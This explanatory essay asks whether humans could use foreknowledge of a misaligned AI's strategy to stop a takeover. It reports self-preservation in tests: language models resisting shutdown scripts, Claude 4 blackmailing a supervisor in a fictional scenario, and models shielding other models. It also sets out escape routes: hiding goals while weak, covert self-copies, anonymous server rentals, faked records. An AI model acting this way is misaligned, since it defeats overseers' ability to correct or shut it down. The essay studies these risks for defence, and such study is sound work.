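# Does knowing a powerful AI's plans in advance help humans to stop it?

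## What is the argument that knowing an AI's plans helps humans?

Since the 2000s, researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence have tried to work out what a very capable AI system would do if its goals conflicted with its builders' goals. Many of them make similar forecasts, in which the system behaves well while it is weak, gathers resources, avoids shutdown, and acts against humans once it can win. Some writers think this forecast could help humans, who can study the strategy before any such system exists. Others think that knowing the strategy in outline would not save anyone. The two groups disagree about the value of *foreknowledge*, which means justified beliefs about an AI's goals, strategy, moves or timing, held before it acts.

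### The predicted strategy

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes how ordinary training could produce one in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Suppose that human judges rate an AI's answers, and that training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. One system has learned to tell the truth, and another has learned to say whatever the judges will believe. Both get the same ratings when the judges are right, but the second gets higher ratings when the judges are mistaken and mark down the honest answer, so training favours it. Karnofsky admits that this picture is radically oversimplified, and he assumes that developers take no specific countermeasures.

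In this literature, an AI has "goals" or "wants" something only in a limited sense. Karnofsky compares such an AI to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which aimed at checkmate in the sense that it calculated the results of possible moves and favoured those that fitted a plan ending in checkmate. The argument about takeover doesn't require an AI to have goals in any stronger sense.

*Takeover* means that one or more AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, for example by infiltrating enough computers to disable most of the world's military equipment. Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, also on Cold Takes, that this would not require an AI much smarter than people. He imagines that the first AI able to do everything a human can do while working remotely from a computer arrives around 2036, and he takes his cost estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya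 Cotra. Whoever trained the AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, even before they earned any money to rent more machines.

The reason to expect a system with an odd goal to seek control is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals, such as resources and survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, using the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot whose only goal is to play good chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play while it is off. In a conference talk on the paper, he said such a robot would also copy itself onto other machines, protect its goals from being changed, and collect matter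 and energy without much regard for whoever was using them.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned this into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents (he does not say all) are likely to pursue them. Carlsmith is similarly cautious in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), writing that agents with problematic objectives would "plausibly" have incentives to seek power over humans.

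Bostrom's paper also lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent system would pursue: from what its designers meant to build, from the human whose mind they copied, or from the reasons that almost any goal would give it. The designers' intentions don't help predict a misaligned AI, because the designers failed to build what they meant to, and the second method applies only if somebody has scanned a brain. The forecast therefore rests almost entirely on the third method. Bostrom thinks this method works better the more intelligent the agent is, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would serve its goals. The argument that knowing an AI's plans helps humans starts from the idea that, in this one respect, a stronger AI should be easier to predict than a weaker one.

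The last part of the argument is the *treacherous turn*, in which a misaligned AI behaves well while weak and turns against humans once it expects to win. Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In one of his examples, an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy gives excellent service while that is the best means available, then puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain once it can. If it thinks of this plan before it is strong enough to carry it out, it hides the plan. People testing it would therefore see good behaviour, as they would from a safe system.

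According to LessWrong's entry on the *Treacherous Turn*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that it would be much easier for a system with limited resources to acquire human values than to fake them, just as people find a web of lies hard to maintain. The entry calls his alternative to the treacherous turn the "sordid stumble". If Goertzel is right, a system with bad values would probably reveal them early.

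### The argument, step by step

Put together, these claims yield an argument that humans hold an advantage:

1. A capable misaligned AI would probably follow a known long-term strategy: behave well, gather resources, avoid shutdown, and act against humans once it can win.
2. Early on, the AI is weak and depends on humans, who own the computers it runs on and can turn them off.
3. Humans who know the strategy can interfere with it during that early period.
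4. The AI's predictability is therefore a weakness, and one that humans can exploit.

Writers who are pessimistic about the outcome accept much of this argument. Karnofsky grants something close to step 2. He writes that if it became obvious to everyone that AI systems were trying to defeat humanity, humans could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers, which would drastically reduce the number of systems. In his scenario, the systems must therefore first find somewhere safe to run.

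Seth Ahrenbach states step 3 forcefully in *More thoughts on the human AGI war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with abilities as broad as a human's.) Ahrenbach treats the conflict as a game that has already begun, in which humans get an unknown number of moves before the opponent can answer any of them. He suggests locks in computer chips that halt work after a set amount of computation until someone enters a key, treaties that pause development, and automatic threats against something the AI values. He expects the future AI to know about all of these, so no move may depend on secrecy. He also expects that any moves humans make after it arrives will probably fail. He therefore sees the head start, the period in which humans can act before a dangerous AI exists or is able to respond, as a reason to hurry rather than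 a reassurance.

Three replies recur in the literature, each aimed at a different step. The first, against step 3, is that the AI's moves would stay unknown, so humans may know what the AI is after and still not know what to block. Bostrom makes this point in the paper that sets out the convergence thesis, where he says that the intermediate goals are predictable but the specific actions are not. The Alignment Forum's article *Instrumental convergence* connects it to Vingean uncertainty, the position of a spectator who is sure that the stronger chess player will win but cannot predict the next move. The second reply, mainly against step 2, is that humans would underestimate the AI and so may believe that they are still in the early period when it is over. According to the third reply, step 4 does not follow even if humans could interfere many times, because a takeover that nobody can reverse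 needs to succeed only once.

### Five things that "knowing the plan" can mean

In step 1, the strategy is "known", and much depends on how much that word covers. A company might be running an AI that aims to get computers nobody can switch off. It aims for this because its final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, but no one at the company has discovered that reason. (Bostrom often uses pi as his example of a goal with nothing human in it.) People could have five levels of foreknowledge about this system.

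Humans might know the AI's *final goal*. Engineers who learned that it wanted to compute as many digits of pi as possible could retrain it or decline to release it, since this is not what they set out to build. They might also do nothing, because the goal sounds harmless to anyone who hasn't considered what computing digits without limit would require.

They might know its *intermediate goals*, here the wish for secure computers, which they could infer without knowing that its final goal involves pi. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare this to knowing that drivers will stop for fuel without knowing where they are going. Just as someone looking for those drivers can watch the petrol stations, humans who expect an AI to need computers can record who buys and rents them in bulk, guard the data centres,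 and keep control of the power switches. Computing power would then be a *chokepoint*, something that every workable version of the plan needs and that humans can watch or withhold.

Someone who knows the AI's *general strategy* also knows how it would get its computers. Karnofsky sketches two routes. The AI could persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting servers and property in their own names. Or it could exploit security holes in the company's own servers and fake the records to show the machines doing the company's work. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a longer sequence. The AI first avoids showing any sign that might lead people to shut it down. It secretly gets a copy of itself running, then hides smaller copies where nobody would look. It hires people who each do one innocent-looking task without knowing about the others, and through them it builds its own supply chains and factories.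 Finally, it removes humans' ability to interfere. A security team that expected this pattern could check what the servers were really computing, find out who was behind anonymous rentals, and not treat a spotless record as proof of good intentions, though it still wouldn't know the exact form of what it was looking for.

Knowing an AI's *specific plan* is more useful for stopping a given attempt than any other kind of knowledge. Suppose the AI intends to copy itself through a flaw in one backup server to a warehouse that a particular contractor has leased. An engineer can repair the flaw and someone can phone the contractor, which stops this attempt with very little effort, though the AI may have another plan.

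Finally, knowing the plan could reveal its *timing*, including when the AI will copy itself and when it will stop cooperating. People who knew the date could act before it and concentrate their guards around it. Without a date, they have to keep every precaution running indefinitely, and someone will eventually want to drop some of them to save resources. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a partial clue about the timing, though not a date. An AI that does not want to share the world with a rival superintelligence has to move before someone builds one, which might push a young system to act before it is ready.

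A person can have some of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A tip that something will happen on Friday gives the timing but not the plan. The convergence thesis describes intermediate goals without specifying the final goal, and the treacherous turn adds a general strategy, but neither includes details such as a particular server or day.

### Would warning signs be enough?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky imagines a reader asking whether humans would notice the signs of a takeover "and be able to nip it in the bud". He replies, "I would guess we would see some warning signs", but doubts that seeing them would be enough. He compares the case with civil wars and revolutions, which also have warning signs, yet where open fighting can break out fast once enough people believe that they can act together and win.

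The reader and Karnofsky could agree on everything up to the general strategy. A government may know that a province resents it and that rebels there are waiting for a chance to rise, and still be surprised by when they do. In Karnofsky's longer scenario, AI systems mostly behave well while their numbers grow. A few cause trouble, but people keep using AI.

A sign of this kind would be easier to overlook than a *warning shot*, which is a visible failure or failed attempt by an AI that reveals the danger while humans can still respond. The LessWrong post *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* gives the example of an AI about as smart as a very smart politician that escapes, tries to take over the world, and gets no further than North Korea before it is stopped. The post argues that anything like this is unlikely, because few systems would be strong enough to frighten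 people but too weak to win, and a system in that range would probably recognise its position and wait.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more hopeful. Early writers often assumed that events would go from "seems fine" to "we lose" with nothing in between. The essay argues that this assumption has weakened, partly because AI abilities have turned out so uneven and partly because progress may be slow or fizzle. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Maybe". They expect any such event to come from a much weaker AI than the kind they fear, so people could draw some other lesson from it. For instance, if a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might conclude that the real danger was the wrong users, and that they should hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

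## How much of a powerful AI's strategy can be predicted?

People can know what an opponent will achieve without knowing what it will do next. Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess program Stockfish 17 as their example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page of the online supplement to their book. Anyone who could predict each of Stockfish's moves could play as well as Stockfish by making those moves. No human plays that well, so no human can predict them all, but it is easy to predict that Stockfish will win.

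The first section called this state Vingean uncertainty. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who recalled that when he tried to write about a mind of this kind, the editor John Campbell sent him a rejection letter saying that nobody could write such a story. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, explains the idea by comparing two chess programs. Suppose a human playing Deep Blue assigns a probability to each move it might make. If there are twenty legal moves and the human has no idea which is best, each gets 5 percent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The human's predictions about the next move are the same for both programs, but the human should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

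If Deep Blue plays a move that looked unlikely, the move is probably strong for reasons the human missed, and the human's position is worse than it seemed, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A security team that sees a very capable AI do something odd should therefore be slow to dismiss it as a malfunction.

If the AI that aims to compute as many digits of pi as possible is far more capable than the staff of the company that runs it, they can be fairly confident that it would succeed in getting computers nobody can switch off. Arbital compares inferring an intermediate goal like this to examining an alien machine. People could recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electricity, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for. But the company's staff couldn't work out that the AI planned to use one backup server and a contractor's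 warehouse, or when it would act, because it would use its greater ability to choose both the route and the timing. They could foresee the general strategy, for instance that an AI whose goals conflicted with theirs would hide those goals while it was weak, but not how it would hide them.

Even a forecast of the outcome can be wrong, since humans have occasionally beaten superhuman game programs by finding a particular weakness. It may also be possible to predict an AI's moves. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that a person could in theory learn Deep Blue's next move by working through all its calculations on paper, but concedes that this would take far too long. A quicker method is for developers to run a copy of an AI in a simulated situation and watch what it does. This works only if the copy behaves as it would in the real situation, which it may not do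 if it recognises the test.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that knowing an AI's goals is any easier than predicting its behaviour. They are responding to the common view that we needn't predict the next move of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, because we know that it is trying to win. They argue that people find out a trained system's goals by predicting what it will do. For example, a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze might have learned to solve mazes or to prefer red floors. If it prefers red floors, it could start painting the ground when given a can of red paint.

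They also argue that the problem may have no solution. They claim that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. If a simple procedure could predict whether an AI's decisions would be harmful, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and learn the result without that thinking. So no such procedure can exist. The argument rests on an assumption that they defend as intuitively plausible but don't claim to prove. It is also about certainty, and a security team can choose its defenses with much less than that. The worry about the robot is harder to answer, and it explains why instrumental convergence is so important here. If that thesis is right, people could know an AI's intermediate goals even if they have failed to discover its final goal.

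### Options that humans never considered

People may also be unable to list the kinds of move open to an AI. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an agent is *cognitively uncontainable* when humans can't foresee all the strategies it might use. Even an AI less capable than humans overall may be uncontainable if it searches possibilities that people find hard to think about. This would explain many anecdotes about programs that solved problems in bizarre ways.

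In a strong form of uncontainability, humans wouldn't recognise the AI's solution if they saw it, because it relies on facts they don't know. An 11th-century householder who wanted a cooler house might think of running cold river water over surfaces near the house. But they wouldn't recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they don't know the physics that makes it work.

Simple games are an exception. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the person can play perfectly too. But Arbital adds that the program runs on a physical computer, and the game would no longer be simple if the program could use the computer's transistors as a radio transmitter, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

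This matters for chokepoints because something is a chokepoint only if every workable plan needs it. Someone who wanted to keep the 11th-century house hot might have guarded the river, but an air conditioner would have cooled the house without it. Cutting off every source of energy would have stopped both methods. Broad physical requirements such as energy and computing power are therefore safer to rely on as chokepoints than any particular way of getting them, though humans could still misjudge how much of either an AI needs.

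### Would an AI seek power at all?

So far the intermediate goals have been treated as the predictable part, but several philosophers dispute even that. Much of the dispute concerns an argument in Carlsmith's 2021 report, which Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates as six premises about the world by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
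2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the claim that misaligned systems will seek power. It also supports the claim that alignment is hard, because it suggests that power would help a system achieve almost any useful goal.

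Carlsmith has since listed what an AI would need before a takeover attempt made sense for it. It must be able to make and carry out complicated plans, and know enough about the world to notice a way to take over. It must also care about what happens in the world over a long enough period. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year. Finally, the attempt must look better to the AI than the alternatives, given its chance of success, how bad failure would be, any aversion to the steps involved, and what the AI could get by behaving well. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument leaves out these trade-offs by assuming an AI so powerful that it could easily take over in many different ways.

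Researchers have tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence mathematically. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), they showed that in a wide class of environments, the best policies for randomly chosen goals tend to move towards states with more power. As a simplified example, suppose that an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and that each is equally likely to be the one it values most. Staying on keeps the other nine within reach, so nine out of ten random goals favour staying on.

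David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes three objections to this kind of proof. First, it covers only keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which is much less than seeking power over humanity. Second, it treats goals as if nobody had chosen them, but developers choose how to train a system and will reject many possibilities. Third, it models the agent with simple forms of reinforcement learning (training by reward), but an agent able to overpower humanity would presumably have a far richer mind and understand why doing so would be wrong.

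In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that are easily confused: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that agents will therefore tend to pursue power, and that they will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity is permanently disempowered. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals could likewise decide against seizing power that would help with some of them. The takeover argument needs the third claim, but he thinks its defenders have mostly argued only that power is useful, which is a much weaker claim.

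Carlsmith's defenders can reply that a misaligned AI is one that lacks the right scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. To test the old worry that a machine will take instructions too literally, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models understand such instructions better than the worry assumes, but weak evidence about what a system would do, because a model can describe the right action in a conversation and take a different one while working on a task.

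J. Dmitri Gallow's criticism doesn't depend on an AI having morals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly chosen desires, and asks whether Sia would choose any of its *n* available actions with a probability above one in *n*. He finds that Sia would tend to leave less to chance, keep its existing desires, and make choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or self-improvement, the other goals on Bostrom's list.

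Part of the reason is that pursuing something has downsides. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his aims, but he probably won't try to become one, because he values his time more than the money. If Sia's only desire were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk. Some people reply that a superintelligence could gather resources with very little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides are small for Sia is already assuming something about what Sia wants.

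Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is in doubt. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning can't proceed until someone explains what it means for an action to "promote" a goal.

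In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to defend the part of the thesis he thinks is right. He treats an agent's position as a set of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set. On this definition, survival tends to be useful. If a surviving agent can do nothing and get the same result as if it had died, it loses nothing by surviving and may gain something.

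But many choices can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster would choose the first, because the second leaves at least a 1/6 chance of disaster. An agent that wants one particular outcome would choose the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Neither power is greater in general, so someone who doesn't know the agent's goals can't say which it would choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of power could predict the choices of agents with unknown goals in every case.

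He thinks this matters much less for an AI within reach of near-absolute power, which he defines as being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power helps with almost every goal, unless the AI can already expect a very good result without it or would lose a great deal by trying to get it. In a world of many powerful agents, where no one can hope for such control, instrumental convergence may be of little use for prediction. The forecast would then be least reliable early on, when humans have the best chance of using it, and most reliable once an AI is strong.

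Critics of the takeover argument often add that conquest is usually a bad way to get things. People with very different values share the world and mostly trade with one another, since trade is cheaper than war and failed wars are ruinous. An AI that wanted computers could earn money and rent them. How well this comparison applies to AI depends on the balance of power. Trade is attractive when the other side can refuse, retaliate or offer something that would be lost in a fight, and a much stronger AI might face none of these constraints. An AI that expected its developers to delete and replace it next month would also have less to lose by fighting than a prosperous trader does. But if gathering resources lawfully makes sense for AIs with good and bad goals alike, human defenders can't tell from a large order for servers which kind they are dealing with.

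*The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of instrumental convergence, concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". This weakens the forecast that AIs will try to take over more than it weakens the proposal to prepare for a takeover. A bank can lock its vault without predicting that any particular customer is a thief, as long as it knows what a thief would need to reach. Similarly, humans could guard computing power because a takeover would require it, without being sure that any AI will attempt one. They would still need some idea of how likely an attempt is, because security costs money and people will not keep paying for it indefinitely if they think the danger is remote.

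### What language models do in tests

Philosophers can't settle from first principles whether real systems seek power, so researchers also test language models directly. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive test of whether models resist shutdown. Schlatter's team gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the team told each model that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

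The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. When they explained that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 resisted 67 percent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when they said the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

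Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from this test. Staying on would have caused no harm, there was only one task, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, offers a simpler explanation of the original behaviour. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same setting and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. Resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that the team also eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them that they were about to be wiped and replaced by something more capable. A system that valued its own survival would presumably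 have resisted harder on hearing that.

This explanation doesn't rule out instrumental convergence, because a model that stays on to finish its maths problems is doing what Omohundro expected of his chess robot. But the effect may be narrow. The model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task, and that reason disappears when someone changes the instructions. The takeover argument depends on something more durable, such as a goal from training that instructions don't remove, and the experiments on shutdown scripts haven't found anything like that.

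Another set of experiments gave models a chance to do harm. In one, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic called this behaviour *agentic misalignment*. Its account, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), describes blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Models from every major provider Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do such things, which it attributes to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion.

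These results fit the forecast better than the maths problems do, because the harmful act was a means of avoiding shutdown and nobody had asked for it. They also weaken Thorstad's appeal to the moral understanding of language models, since that understanding evidently didn't prevent the behaviour. But the scenarios were artificial. They supplied both a threat and a ready-made way to stop it, and according to the same account, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. A model that shows "at least some willingness" may still behave well in most runs. An office's security staff could reasonably decide that models shouldn't have unsupervised access to both damaging secrets and an email account, without concluding that all models want to survive.

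### Errors without a strategy

Foreseeing a strategy requires that the system has one. A system that behaves badly in a different way each time may do a lot of damage, but knowing about power and resources won't help anyone to anticipate it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models are when they go wrong. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

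error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, and 1 if its wrong answers scatter without bias.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples for each question. In every setting, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its errors were, even among attempts at the same question. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected.

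Greater ability didn't reliably make models more coherent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall and were more coherent on easy questions, but they tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the models' size improved their ability to learn the right target more than their ability to keep moving towards it. Hägele and colleagues expect future AIs to cause something like industrial accidents, and to be less likely to pursue the wrong goal consistently.

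If the researchers are right, a failing AI would resemble RandomBlue more than Deep Blue. Its odd moves would mostly be mistakes, and humans would do better to install general safeguards, such as backups and limits on what any single action can affect, than to study its goals. But the tests can't show how a model with a bad goal would behave, because the questions had known right answers and the researchers saw no meaningful flaw in what the models had been trained to do. They warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, the consistent part of the error could come to make up most of it as models improve. They also found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced incoherence, cutting the variance roughly in proportion to the number averaged. This is hard to do with actions in the world, which usually can't be undone and repeated, but a system can check its plans before it acts.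 All the models tested dated from 2025, so newer ones may be steadier over long tasks.

### Forecasts that may cause what they predict

Language models learn from text that people have written, so their bad behaviour may be partly imitation. University of California researchers found in 2026 that models sometimes act to protect other models from shutdown. One explanation they considered, Fortune (2026) reports, is that the models are imitating human writing, in which people try to save their relatives and even strangers. Models are also trained on fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI, and they might learn from both that the treacherous turn is how an AI acts. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

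Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four small language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they differed only in the material about AI in their training text. The first model was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The documents showed AIs misbehaving for the third model and behaving well under pressure for the fourth. The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios and had them choose between a good action and a bad one that would give an AI something useful, such as resources or survival.

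| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI clearly affected the models' choices, but the extra stories of bad AI had a modest effect, and none on scenarios the stories hadn't covered. The researchers then gave all the models the kind of further training that companies use to make a chatbot helpful and safe. Afterwards, the model trained on stories of bad AI chose badly *less* often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to target in later training. Adding such stories in other ways did produce a lasting increase in bad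 choices. The benefit of stories about good AI also lasted. When the researchers prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those stories chose badly 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

The models only chose between two written options rather than carrying out a plan, and much larger models may respond differently. Still, the results give forecasters little reason to stop publishing. Removing nearly all discussion of AI reduced bad choices much less than adding good examples did. Ending publication would also deprive human readers of the warnings. If some models do learn the strategy from published predictions, their behaviour would be more dangerous. It would also be easier to recognise than the behaviour of an AI that worked out its own strategy, because the people guarding the models could read the same predictions.

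## When does knowing an opponent's plan help?

A correct forecast of an AI's strategy helps humans only if it lets them choose a better action than they would have chosen without it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a way to measure how much better that action is.

Suppose that a defender gives a probability to each plan an opponent might follow. A defender who will learn the plan in time can choose the best response to it, whichever plan it turns out to be. A defender who won't learn it has to pick one response for all of them. The *value of foreknowledge* is the difference between the two expected results:

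value of foreknowledge = Σₛ p(s) · maxᵣ u(r, s) − maxᵣ Σₛ p(s) · u(r, s)

Here *s* is one of the opponent's plans, p(*s*) is its probability, *r* is one of the defender's responses, and u(*r*, *s*) measures how well the defender does using *r* against *s*. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) uses the same quantity to work out how much utility a player should give up to learn another player's move.

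Knowing an opponent's plan can't have negative value if the opponent doesn't change the plan because somebody is going to learn it, since the defender is free to ignore what it learns. The value is zero when no available response changes the outcome, or when one response is best against every plan and the defender would have chosen it anyway. So a defender who gains nothing from learning the plan may be helpless, or may already be as well placed as possible.

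### Guarding one of two routes

Suppose the AI from the earlier example, which wants computers nobody can switch off, can copy itself out of the company through a backup server or a contractor's laptop. It is equally likely to use either, and the security team has enough people to watch only one. The AI always escapes if the team watches the wrong route, and escapes with probability *b* if the team watches the right one.

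A team that knows the AI's route stops it with probability 1 − b. Without that knowledge, the team watches the right route half the time, so the probability falls to (1 − b)/2.

| Chance that the AI gets past a guard (b) | Chance of stopping it, route unknown | Chance of stopping it, route known | Gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| 0.2 | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
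| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | none |

Knowing the route doubles the team's chances at every level except the last, but doubling a very small chance doesn't help much. Against an AI that beats a guard nine times in ten, the team would do better to improve its guards. If new monitoring tools cut *b* from 0.9 to 0.5, the chance of stopping the AI would rise from 5 to 25 percent without anyone learning the route. Against the weaker AI in the second row, perfect guards would raise the chance only from 40 to 50 percent, whereas knowing the route would raise it to 80. Knowing the plan therefore helps most when the defenders could stop the AI if they were in the right place.

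Knowing the plan also helps more when the AI has more routes to choose from. With ten equally likely routes and one guard, a team facing an AI with a *b* of 0.2 stops it 8 percent of the time if the team has to guess the route and 80 percent if the team knows it. A more capable AI would probably find more routes, which makes a tip more useful, but it would probably also be better at getting past guards, which makes a tip less useful. With ten routes and a *b* of 0.9, a perfect tip raises the team's chance of stopping the AI from 1 percent to 10 percent.

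An imperfect tip is still useful. In the two-route case, a source who names the right route 70 percent of the time gives the team a 56 percent chance of stopping the weaker AI, compared with 40 percent if it guesses.

### Habits and coin tosses

Humans may never get a tip about a particular route, but they might learn an AI's habits, which can help even if they can't predict any single move. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. One player, Even, wins a penny from the other, Odd, if the coins match, and loses a penny if they don't. Suppose Even learns that Odd shows heads 70 percent of the time. Even should then show heads every time, and can expect to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 pennies per round.

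However, Even is now completely predictable. If Odd notices and switches to tails, Even loses a penny every round. Odd's safer option is to toss the coin and show whatever comes up. Even's expected gain is then zero no matter what Even does, and it stays zero if Odd explains the method in advance.

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this general kind has strategies like Odd's coin toss. His theorem covers games with two players and a finite number of moves in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, known as *zero-sum* games. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains it by imagining an extremely cautious player. She has to choose a *mixed strategy*, which gives each of her moves a probability, and she assumes that her opponent will make whichever reply hurts her most. She picks the mixture whose worst case is least bad. Her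 opponent can be just as cautious, and pick the mixture that leaves her the least to gain. The theorem states that these two calculations give the same number:

max over σ₁ of min over s₂ of u₁(σ₁, s₂) = min over σ₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, σ₂)

In this formula u₁ is the first player's payoff, σ₁ and σ₂ are the players' mixed strategies, and s₁ and s₂ are single moves. The result is the *value* of the game, the average payoff that the first player can guarantee herself and that a competent opponent can prevent her from exceeding. Because her guarantee holds even against the most damaging reply, she loses nothing by announcing her mixed strategy, as long as she keeps each randomly drawn move secret until she plays it.

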